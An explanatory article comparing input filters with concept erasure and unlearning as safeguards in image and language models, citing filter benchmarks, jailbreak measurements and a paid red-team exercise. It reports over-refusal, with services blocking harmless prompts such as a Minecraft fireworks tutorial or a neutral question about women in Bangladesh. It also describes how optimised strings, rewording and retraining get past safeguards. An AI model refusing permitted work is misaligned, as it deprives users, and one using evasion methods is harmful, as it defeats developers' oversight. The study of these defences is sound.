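# Input Screening versus Capability Removal in Generative AI Models

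## What are the two defences, and where in a model do they act?

Input screening and capability removal are two ways to stop a generative model, a program that produces images or text on request, from producing content its developer forbids. Input screening leaves the model unchanged and checks each request before the model acts on it, usually with a classifier, a separate program that labels inputs with classes such as "safe" and "unsafe". In capability removal, the developer edits the numbers that make up the model, or removes material from its training data, so that it can no longer produce the content whatever anyone asks. Researchers have tried both defences on image generators, mostly to block nudity and violence, and on language models, where much of the effort goes into withholding help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

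Both defences have trouble with requests that look innocent but are meant to produce forbidden content. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls these adversarial prompts, or, more plainly, harmless-looking prompts. As a safe example, suppose a developer forbids an image generator to draw churches, and a user asks for "a building with a steeple where people worship". The request doesn't contain the word "church", yet an ordinary generator would very likely draw one. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), a paper that helped start the field of editing image generators, included "church" among the ten object classes it tested for erasure, along with golf balls and chain saws. A separate edited model was trained for each class.

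The wording of such a prompt doesn't show the intent behind it. An architecture student might type the same sentence about the steeple without knowing that churches are off limits. Some unwanted images also appear without any attacker. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 4,703 prompts from real users and found that the image generator Stable Diffusion sometimes produced nudity or violence from prompts that mentioned neither.

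### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion, a family of diffusion models that anyone can download, is the usual test bed for this research. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of its words. The denoising network then removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and the decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

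The denoising network is the part of the model that draws the image. Developers train it by adding random noise to images and having it predict that noise, minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a portion of the noise the network predicts, often 50 times. The result is a new image that resembles those in the training data.

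The text gets in through cross-attention. An attention layer lets each element of its input collect information from other elements, in proportion to how well they match. In cross-attention, every patch of the half-finished picture supplies a "query" and every piece of the prompt supplies a "key" and a "value". The layer scores each query against all the keys, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and hands the patch a mixture of the values in those shares. In symbols, with Q for the queries, K for the keys, V for the values and m for the length of a key:

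shares = softmax(QKᵀ / √m), output = shares × V

A patch near the top of the picture might therefore take most of its information from "steeple". The paper behind Stable Diffusion, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), added this mechanism as a general way to steer the network and used it with sketched layouts as well as text.

Self-attention uses the same arithmetic, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so no text enters the layer directly. It relates parts of the image to each other, so that the steeple sits on the roof and the shadows all fall in the same direction.

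A further device sets how strongly the prompt steers the result. It goes by the name of classifier-free guidance, and the "classifier" in the name has nothing to do with safety: an older technique had steered generation with a separate image classifier, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do without it. Their images came with class labels, such as "malamute", and during training they dropped the label at random from some examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. In text-to-image models a text takes the place of the label. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, the conditional one with the prompt and the unconditional one with a blank, and the program combines them:

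guided prediction = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional)

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. At a scale of 0 the program ignores the prompt, at 1 it uses the conditional prediction as it stands, and above 1 it moves past that prediction and away from the unconditional one, as the textbook treatment in *Generative Models* (2026) sets out. A common setting is 7.5. If the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.20 and the conditional prediction is 0.24, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04, or 0.50. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w that equals the scale minus one, which can confuse anyone comparing papers.)

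Input screening accepts or rejects a prompt before the first denoising step. The simplest filters check the words of the prompt. Others, such as Latent Guard, check the embeddings produced by the text encoder, which may reveal similarities in meaning that the wording hides. GuardT2I translates the embeddings back into ordinary language and checks the resulting text.

Capability removal acts on the encoder, the denoising network or, at an earlier stage, the training images. Researchers call the editing of a trained image generator to remove a capability concept erasure. Some erasures are text-dependent, meaning they change how the network responds to the embedding of "church" or of chosen similar words. Others are text-agnostic and target the appearance of a church, regardless of the prompt's wording. SafeGen is text-agnostic and edits the self-attention layers so that nude images come out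 obscured. The choice of layers alone does not determine whether an erasure is text-dependent. The 2023 edit that erased "church" was not confined to the cross-attention layers, but it still depended on text because its training used the class name as the prompt.

The guidance formula includes an unconditional term that contains no prompt, which suggests why a text-agnostic edit could work. When Li, Yang and colleagues altered only the network's unconditional predictions and kept the text embedding the same, the pictures drifted so far from the request that their content was hard to make out. Editing the unconditional predictions can therefore override the effect of the prompt.

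This structure is that of the older Stable Diffusion models, and newer generators differ. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX process text and image together in shared attention blocks, so many older erasure methods do not carry over directly, as *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) points out. *EraseAnything++* (2026) notes that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer to edit, although text embeddings still have a roughly linear relation to the attention pattern, which gives erasure methods a target. Some generators are not diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) adapts erasure to autoregressive ones, which generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. The two defences remain distinct in all of these models, but the part that must be edited to remove a capability differs.

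Commercial services put safeguards at several of these points at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filtering of the training data, a language model that refuses some requests before they reach the image generator, and a monitor that checks both the text and images going in and the picture that comes out. OpenAI tested these safeguards together on prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in an unsafe picture shown to the user. For sexual content, blocks were much more common, at 89.1%, with 10.4% safe pictures and 0.52% unsafe ones. The figures do not separate the effect of filtering the training data from other factors that might make a picture safe.

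### From a prompt to a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list based on the tokens that came before it. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

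A model uses two sets of numbers, weights and activations, to process text. The weights are set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, and store the model's knowledge. The activations are the intermediate results at each layer and each token, and they exist only while the model is processing a particular text. A pattern of activations that stands for something, such as the topic of a question, is called an internal representation. Image generators also have weights and activations.

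Input screening checks the prompt before the model produces anything, as it does in an image generator. Capability removal acts on the model's weights or on the data used to train them. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or a skill through further training. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal representations are scrambled when it processes harmful material. Pretraining data filtering removes harmful material from the dataset before pretraining.

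*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of defences for language models, sorts them by stage: filters on the prompt, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that a developer places before the user's words), fine-tuning, interventions while the model is writing, and filters on the finished reply. Only the prompt filters are input screening. Fine-tuning includes both unlearning and training a model to refuse, which are different defences. The list excludes pretraining data filtering because all five stages apply to a model that already exists.

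### Defences that fit neither description

Several common safeguards resemble input screening or capability removal in one way but differ in another. The table sorts them by whether they check the request in advance and whether they change the model.

| Defence | When it takes effect | Judges the request before the model acts? | Changes weights or training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Before the model runs | Yes | No |
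| Capability removal | Whenever the model runs | No | Yes |
| Output checker | During or after generation | No | No |
| Guidance added during sampling | At the denoising steps | No | No |
| Classifier that reads activations | While the model runs | No | No |
| Refusal training | When the model starts its reply | The model does so itself | Yes, but the knowledge can remain |

Stable Diffusion came with an **output checker**, an image classifier that withholds pictures it classifies as inappropriate. The roundabout wording of the steeple prompt would not evade a checker of this kind, because it classifies the picture and not the prompt. In that respect it resembles a text-agnostic edit. But it acts only after the model has generated the church, so anyone who switches it off can still get the picture.

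In language models, checking inputs and checking outputs are no longer clearly separate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic built around an exchange classifier, which reads the model's reply together with the request that led to it. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, which is input screening, and then assesses the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The researchers adopted it because a coded reply can look innocent when read without the request.

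**Guidance added during sampling.** Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, adds a term to the guidance formula. The developer writes down the unwanted concept in words, and at each step the network makes a third noise prediction, conditional on those words. The program then calculates:

guided prediction = unconditional + scale × (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

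The safety term points towards the unwanted concept, so subtracting it steers the picture away from that concept. The term is zero wherever the prompt does not steer the picture towards the concept, and the developer can delay it for the first few steps to preserve the general composition. The method requires no retraining. It is almost the reverse of capability removal because it depends on what the network has already learned about the concept. If a model had truly lost the idea of a church, the method would have nothing to steer away from. It is not screening either, because it rejects no request and the user still gets a picture.

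Researchers classify guidance in different ways. Kim and Qi count it as concept erasure, and they put GuardT2I, which only detects bad prompts, under the same heading. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) groups it with fine-tuning as an internal defence. *When Safety Collides* (2026) treats it as a separate class beside filters and model editing, which seems the best of the three, because guidance leaves the weights unchanged and can be turned off in a line of code. Researchers also disagree about Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers retrained on filtered images. It belongs with capability removal, because users receive a different set of weights and do not receive the filter. Li, Yang and colleagues instead list it among external defences, because a filter cleaned the data.

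Some classifiers read a model's activations while it runs. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image generators. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, a linear classifier scores the difference between the generator's activations with and without the prompt. If the score is too high, generation stops after step 15. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not capability removal. But the decision comes after the generator has done almost a third of its denoising steps, rather than before it starts.

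A detector in this position seems to catch more unsafe prompts than one that reads only the text. With thresholds set so that each detector would wrongly stop 5% of harmless prompts, this one caught 94.9% of unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over nudity and violence, against 25.0% for a text-only classifier. Position doesn't explain the whole gap, because Li, Wu and colleagues fitted a new detector for each generator and each forbidden concept, while the text classifier was ready-made. Anthropic's system uses the same idea for language models. Its linear probes take a weighted sum of the activations at each token and turn it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds little computation, since the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

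Refusal training fine-tunes a language model on examples in which it declines harmful requests. Like capability removal, it changes the weights, but it teaches the model to judge requests and can leave the knowledge behind the refused answers in place. Jailbreaks are evidence of this. Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as the rewording of a request that the model would normally refuse, and rewording could not bring out an answer that the model was unable to give. Developers can also mistake avoidance for removal when they try to erase a concept from an image generator. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes edits that steer the generator away from a concept from edits that destroy its ability to draw it. Both kinds of edit can look successful if the only test is to type the concept's name.

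### What the attacker can reach

How much any of these defences is worth depends on who is attacking and with what. Three levels of access matter.

At the first level, the attacker can only send prompts. Users of a hosted model are in this position because they can reach the model only through the developer's service, with its filters in place. Li, Yang and colleagues assume this level of access for SafeGen. Xu and colleagues' attacker, also at this level, can read the refusals, adjust the wording and try again, and can practise on a substitute model first.

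At the second level the attacker has the weights and leaves them unchanged, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. Input screening then offers little protection, because the person running the model also decides whether to run the filter. Schramowski and colleagues found a public image site producing pictures that Stable Diffusion's own checker would have withheld. The attacker can also calculate exactly how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use that to search for inputs that work, including patterns of numbers that correspond to no words. Lu and colleagues went further and tested whether erased models would finish a picture that the unedited model had begun.

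At the third level, the attacker retrains the model, so capability removal has to withstand an attempt to teach the capability back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that work on erasure has concentrated on whether the concept disappears and whether other images stay good, with limited attention to what happens when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. Even a person with no hostile intent could undo an erasure by accident while adapting the generator to a new style. Retraining does not always require a download, since some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Many studies do not test retraining, and Xu and colleagues expressly exclude it, so a defence that does well in their tests may still fail after a few hours of further training.

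### Attack success rates and false positives

The usual measure of a defence's weakness is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that yield the forbidden content. OpenAI's 1.09% is one such rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this measure misleads.

The first difficulty is that papers count attempts differently. Many count a forbidden request as a success if any one of several tries works. In one published comparison, an attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and gave them undisguised to the language model Llama 2 7B Chat. The earlier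 study had reported a success rate of 31% for one try. With 50 tries at a high randomness setting, they got 83%.

A second difficulty is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output really contains the forbidden content. If it recognises a share h of the true successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then on average:

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

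A judge that is right on 80% of each model's outputs can still make two equally weak models look different. If both models fail half the time, but the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one and mostly misses on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%. The test prompts can also be flawed. The 160 prompts included questions such as how an adult website's subscription model works, which a model can arguably answer without doing anything wrong.

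The other main measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. It should be reported alongside any claim about attacks, since a filter that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. The rates in use vary widely. Li, Wu and colleagues compared their detectors at 5%, which meant at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. That system's successor flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The two Anthropic figures are not strictly false positive rates, because a few of those users may have been asking for something harmful. They are also lower than a hard test set would give, since most everyday requests are unrelated to the forbidden subject. A filter for churches would block few harmless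 requests in a day's ordinary traffic, but a larger share in a set of prompts about castles and town halls.

Screening papers often report the share of unsafe prompts caught. The remaining share overstates the attack success rate, because a prompt that gets past the filter may still fail to produce the forbidden picture. False positive rates are not a useful way to compare screening with capability removal, which blocks no requests and so has a rate of zero by construction. Its drawback is damage to everything else the model generates. In the experiments in *Obliviate*, stronger erasure generally came with worse image quality scores, by an amount that depended on the generator.

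## How does input screening decide what to let through?

An input filter usually scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score passes a threshold the developer has chosen. The main designs differ in what they examine to produce the score, except for the oldest, which doesn't use a score.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

A keyword blocklist is a list of forbidden words, and the program refuses any prompt that contains one. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image service Midjourney uses such a list. Blocklists are quick, take little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they match letters rather than meanings. A filter that looks for "church" anywhere in the text lets through a prompt that describes a building with a steeple, and blocks a request for a portrait of Winston Churchill.

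Liu and colleagues tested a blocklist on prompts written by a language model, half of them safe and half unsafe. The blocklist classified 80.5% of all prompts correctly when the unsafe ones contained the listed words, but only 54.9% when synonyms replaced those words. On a second set of forbidden concepts, the same substitution reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 48.2%. A filter that let everything through would have scored 50%, so on that last test the blocklist must have stopped a larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones.

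Training on labelled examples adjusts a classifier's weights until harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The classifier can then score wordings that were not in its training data. In principle, it can learn to distinguish a medical exercise about gunshot wounds from a request for gore, though both contain "gunshot". Researchers on image generators usually compare their own filters with three commercial text classifiers (OpenAI Moderation, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator and AWS Comprehend) and two ready-made open-source ones, Detoxify and NSFW-text-classifier (NSFW stands for "not safe for work").

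These five classifiers judge only the text, and attack programs can find strings that look like gibberish but have embeddings close to that of a forbidden prompt. Researchers therefore built filters that examine the embedding itself.

### Filters that check the text embedding

Latent Guard uses a blocklist but compares meanings rather than exact words. Liu and colleagues had a language model write an unsafe prompt for each concept on a list of harmful concepts, then a safe version without the concept but otherwise unchanged. For a filter that blocks churches, the pair might be "a wedding in a church" and "a wedding in a garden".

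One kind of filter adds a small trainable layer on top of the generator's own text encoder. The layer uses cross-attention, with the forbidden concept supplying the queries and the words of the prompt supplying the keys and values, so the words related to the concept get most of the weight. Training pulls the embedding of each concept towards its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from the safe version of that prompt and from the other prompts in the batch. The trained filter measures the distance between a user's prompt and every concept on a list, and blocks the prompt if any distance falls below a threshold. The developer can add concepts to the list without retraining.

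The test set, CoPro, has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues kept 145 of the concepts out of training. On these, Latent Guard classified 86.7% of prompts correctly when the concept appeared by name, 82.4% when a synonym replaced it, and 81.9% when a computer-optimised string replaced it. Checking each prompt against a list of 578 concepts added about a thousandth of a second.

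Latent Guard was less accurate on two public collections of prompts from other sources, scoring 79.4% and 70.1% even though Liu and colleagues reset the threshold for each collection. When they cut the concept list to a tenth of its length, accuracy dropped to 54.8% and 56.1%. Latent Guard handles new wording much better than a word list does, but someone still has to think of the concept beforehand.

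Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not the false positive rate, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone. On a test split evenly between safe and unsafe prompts, 86.7% accuracy is compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 27%, depending on how many of the errors are safe prompts flagged as unsafe.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang et al., 2025) uses a smaller part of the embedding and no concept list. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt and represents it, like each word, as 768 numbers. The marker's numbers depend on all the words before it, so they summarize the prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the summaries of harmless prompts and of two kinds of attack formed separate clusters. They trained a three-layer network on about 80% of 19,860 prompts to turn the 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5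 go straight to the generator.

SafeGuider edits the remaining prompts rather than refusing them. It searches for words to delete until the safety score is high enough, while keeping the summary reasonably close to the original, and the generator draws what remains. If the filter wrongly flags a prompt, the user still gets a picture, though it may differ somewhat from the one requested.

The filter missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of prompts about sex and nudity in four attack collections it was not trained on. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless captions from the same collection as its training data, and 0.15% of 2,000 captions from COCO, a set of photographs with descriptions. Those false positive rates are very low, but photo captions are an easy test, as is everyday traffic.

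### Translating the embedding back into words

The filter that Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe in *GuardT2I* works in four steps:

1. The generator's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, as it would anyway.
2. A language model with added cross-attention layers writes out in ordinary English what the embedding represents.
3. A program searches this translation for 25 forbidden words.
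4. Another model measures how similar the translation is to the user's prompt, and the filter blocks the prompt if they differ too much.

Yang and colleagues trained the translator on 10 million captions and their embeddings, with no examples of attacks. A harmless caption comes back almost unchanged. In the examples they print, harmless prompts had similarity scores of 0.90 to 1.00 and attack prompts 0.01 to 0.37. An optimised string that looked like nonsense but steered the generator towards a church would come back as a sentence about a church. The developer can read that sentence to see why the filter blocked the prompt, which a score alone wouldn't show. The filter adds no waiting time because it takes about 0.06 seconds and runs alongside the generator, which needs about 18 seconds to make a picture.

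To compare filters fairly, Yang and colleagues adjusted each one until it caught 95% of the attack prompts, then measured the percentage of harmless prompts it blocked. The table gives these false positive rates. People wrote the prompts in I2P, which Schramowski and colleagues compiled for Safe Latent Diffusion, and attack programs produced the other four sets.

| Filter | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | I2P, sexual | I2P, all | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
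|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | 6.5 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 0.4 | 41.7 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.4 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 59.1 | 0.7 | 25.4 | 27.6 |
| AWS Comprehend | 19.8 | 5.0 | 90.5 | 95.6 | 6.3 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| Detoxify | 51.6 | 13.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 15.1 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 61.5 | 57.6 | 77.5 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 80.0 | 62.7 |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 84.6 | 48.1 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 68.4 | 87.9 | 79.3 |

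GuardT2I has the best average, but it blocks 19% of harmless prompts, which is too many for any service to use it. Its results on I2P fit the way it works. A roundabout but ordinary sentence, such as the steeple prompt, should come through translation mostly unchanged, so the similarity check has nothing to flag. The word list then helps only if the translator writes "church". GuardT2I does better against most of the optimised strings, but not against P4D.

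Yang and colleagues also set GuardT2I to a more usable false positive rate of 5%. Attacks from five of the collections then succeeded 11.7% of the time on average. When the researchers attacked the filter with full knowledge of how it worked, at most 16% of attempts succeeded, or 24% with twice as much searching.

### Moving the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Much of the disagreement between published tests comes from differences in the filters' thresholds. Qi and colleagues tested several of the same filters as Yang and colleagues, but they used each filter's yes-or-no output unchanged instead of adjusting all the filters to the same detection rate. This table shows the percentage of attack prompts about sex and nudity that each filter missed and the percentage of harmless captions that it blocked.

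| Filter | Missed: I2P | Missed: SneakyPrompt | Missed: Ring-A-Bell | Missed: P4D | Blocked: Conceptual Captions | Blocked: COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 70.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 82.0 | 19.0 | 2.1 | 35.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 25.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 14.7 | 29.4 | 35.1 |
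| GuardT2I | 25.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 11.0 | 72.8 | 47.7 |
| SafeGuider | 5.5 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

OpenAI Moderation missed 91% of the sexual prompts from I2P in this test. In the earlier test, it could catch 95% of such prompts, but only by also blocking 35.5% of harmless ones. The service may have changed between the two studies, but the simplest explanation is that its scores ranked sexual prompts above harmless ones fairly well, and its usual threshold was too lenient to block most of the sexual prompts. A high miss rate at one threshold doesn't prove that a filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

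GuardT2I's results are harder to reconcile. In Qi and colleagues' tests, its miss rates were close to those that Yang and colleagues reported at a 5% false positive rate, yet it blocked about half of one set of harmless captions and nearly three quarters of the other. A stricter threshold alone doesn't explain this, because it would have lowered the miss rates too. The harmless prompts may be responsible. The similarity check flags any prompt that the translator renders badly, and Qi and colleagues took their captions from different collections than the one the translator was trained on. Yang and colleagues also saw false alarms on rare terms. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a false positive rate from a paper will hold for real users' prompts.

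When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests blocked by even a very accurate filter are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is better than almost any result in the tables above. The filter blocks 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

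The next table adds two more settings for the same filter. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.01% | 800 | about 1,000 | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| Strict | 99% | 1% | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |

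Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. Most developers would reject that tradeoff for nude pictures, but some would accept it for a more serious harm, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

How often a block is correct depends as much on the proportion of harmful requests as on the filter. If a million of the 10 million requests were harmful, the middle setting would catch 950,000 of them and wrongly block 9,000 others, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. Researchers often test filters on sets of requests that are about half harmful, where nearly every block looks justified.

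### Language models as guards

A general-purpose language model can screen requests with no special training. The developer writes down what to block, adds the user's request and asks the model whether to block it. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model. It classified about 75% of the CoPro prompts correctly when the forbidden concept appeared by name, and about 87% when an optimised string replaced it. It was more accurate than Latent Guard on those strings, but it took 0.38 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard.

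Fine-tuning a language model for screening can make it both more accurate and cheaper to run. Meta's Llama Guard is a family of such models. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested Llama Guard 2, which Meta has since replaced, and several other guards on the single task of stopping a language model from helping anyone make a bomb. Most of these guards judged the model's reply, and Llama Guard 2 read the request as well, so they are not pure input screens, but the difficulty with the threshold is the same.

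Wang and colleagues used an unusually strict test for guards, the filters that rate text for harm. They collected replies that human judges counted as real help with a bomb, found the one that the guard rated least harmful, and set the guard's threshold just low enough to catch it. Then they counted how many ordinary requests the guard would refuse at that threshold. They considered a guard broken if it refused more than 5% of them.

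With the shorter of two instruction prompts, Llama Guard 2 could stop 321 known jailbreaks without refusing any ordinary requests. It had to refuse 5.8% of ordinary requests to stop attacks from a program that kept rewriting its prompts until one worked, and 38.3% to stop attacks using a string optimised against the guard itself. The attackers had more access than a normal user, since they could read the guard's instructions and query its probabilities.

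Wang and colleagues also built a guard in which GPT-4o worked through a checklist and a program blocked anything that departed from the expected format. It refused 0.12% of ordinary requests and failed to stop one of the 321 known jailbreaks. Because the guard had no adjustable threshold, it could stop that one only by refusing everything, so its score on that test was 100%. Treating one failure in 321 as total failure is harsh, but it suits a harm that a single successful jailbreak could cause.

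### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published a larger test of language-model guards, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs detailed and reliable answers at many steps, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on all of them.

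The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of what the classifiers should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted ones include high-school chemistry, common medicines and soap making. The permitted list also contains harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to counterfeit money, so that the classifier learns to detect chemical weapons content rather than harmful content in general.

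A language model without safety training then wrote requests for all the categories, and replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by combining them with known jailbreak methods. They also added harmless material from other sources. Including examples generated from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%.

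Two versions of Claude, fine-tuned on this data, serve as the classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template that describes the task and predicts the next word of a verdict, and the probability of that word is the score. The input classifier also blocks attempts to teach the model a code, since a coded reply could get past the second classifier.

The output classifier reads the reply alone. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as the estimate passes the threshold. Its training minimises

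loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting whether the full reply is harmful)

The first term of the training loss keeps the classifier competent at ordinary language, and λ sets how much weight that term gets. The second term trains the classifier to recognise a harmful reply from its opening words. Anthropic later moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together.

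Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most anyone got in full detail was six answers, counting all of that person's attempts together.

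This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to deploy. The result showed that a strict enough pair of classifiers could resist months of paid attacks, but not whether a usable pair could. One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

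They also reran a tenth of the attackers' prompts on different versions of the system to measure how much each part contributed. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it further to 0.5%. Input screening therefore accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts. The starting rate was low because many attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model's answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

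The second system, built for practical use, covered only chemical weapons, ran on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers cut the success rate of a large automated set of jailbreaks, including types absent from their training data, from 86% to under 5%. No human team attacked this version directly.

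The screening raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, so the hypothetical service with 10 million requests would refuse 38,000 more of them. It also increased computation by 23.7%. Nearly all of the extra computation went to reading prompts, which averaged about 19,300 tokens, compared with about 600 for replies.

Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on graduate-level questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, and Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from limited understanding of chemistry and will become less common as models improve. That seems plausible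 for hard but innocent questions, but a better understanding of chemistry would not help with questions that a chemist and a poisoner might ask in the same words.

### How often services block harmless requests

Several benchmarks measure over-blocking with requests that mention a sensitive subject but ask for nothing harmful. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is one for image generators, with 4,600 prompts in nine categories. Two of the generators tested refused to draw a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. The table shows the share of prompts each service refused from a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and a matching set of 1,785 harmful ones. The rates for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT come from 100 prompts per category.

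| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3, through the programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Services that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The two versions of DALL-E 3 look like the same system with two different thresholds, as Cheng and colleagues also suspect. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain why FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and only 58.4% of the harmful ones. No threshold would fix this, because the filter tended to rate the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

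These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, keeping only those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The rates also don't measure input screening alone, because FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 block pictures after generating them, and Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3 combine prompt filters with image filters. All of these generators are now old.

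Newer services still differ widely. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For requests about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0%. Some of the prompts invite stereotypes, so not every refusal was a mistake, but Nano Banana 2 also refused neutral prompts, including one about social attitudes towards women in Bangladesh that it refused on all three tries.

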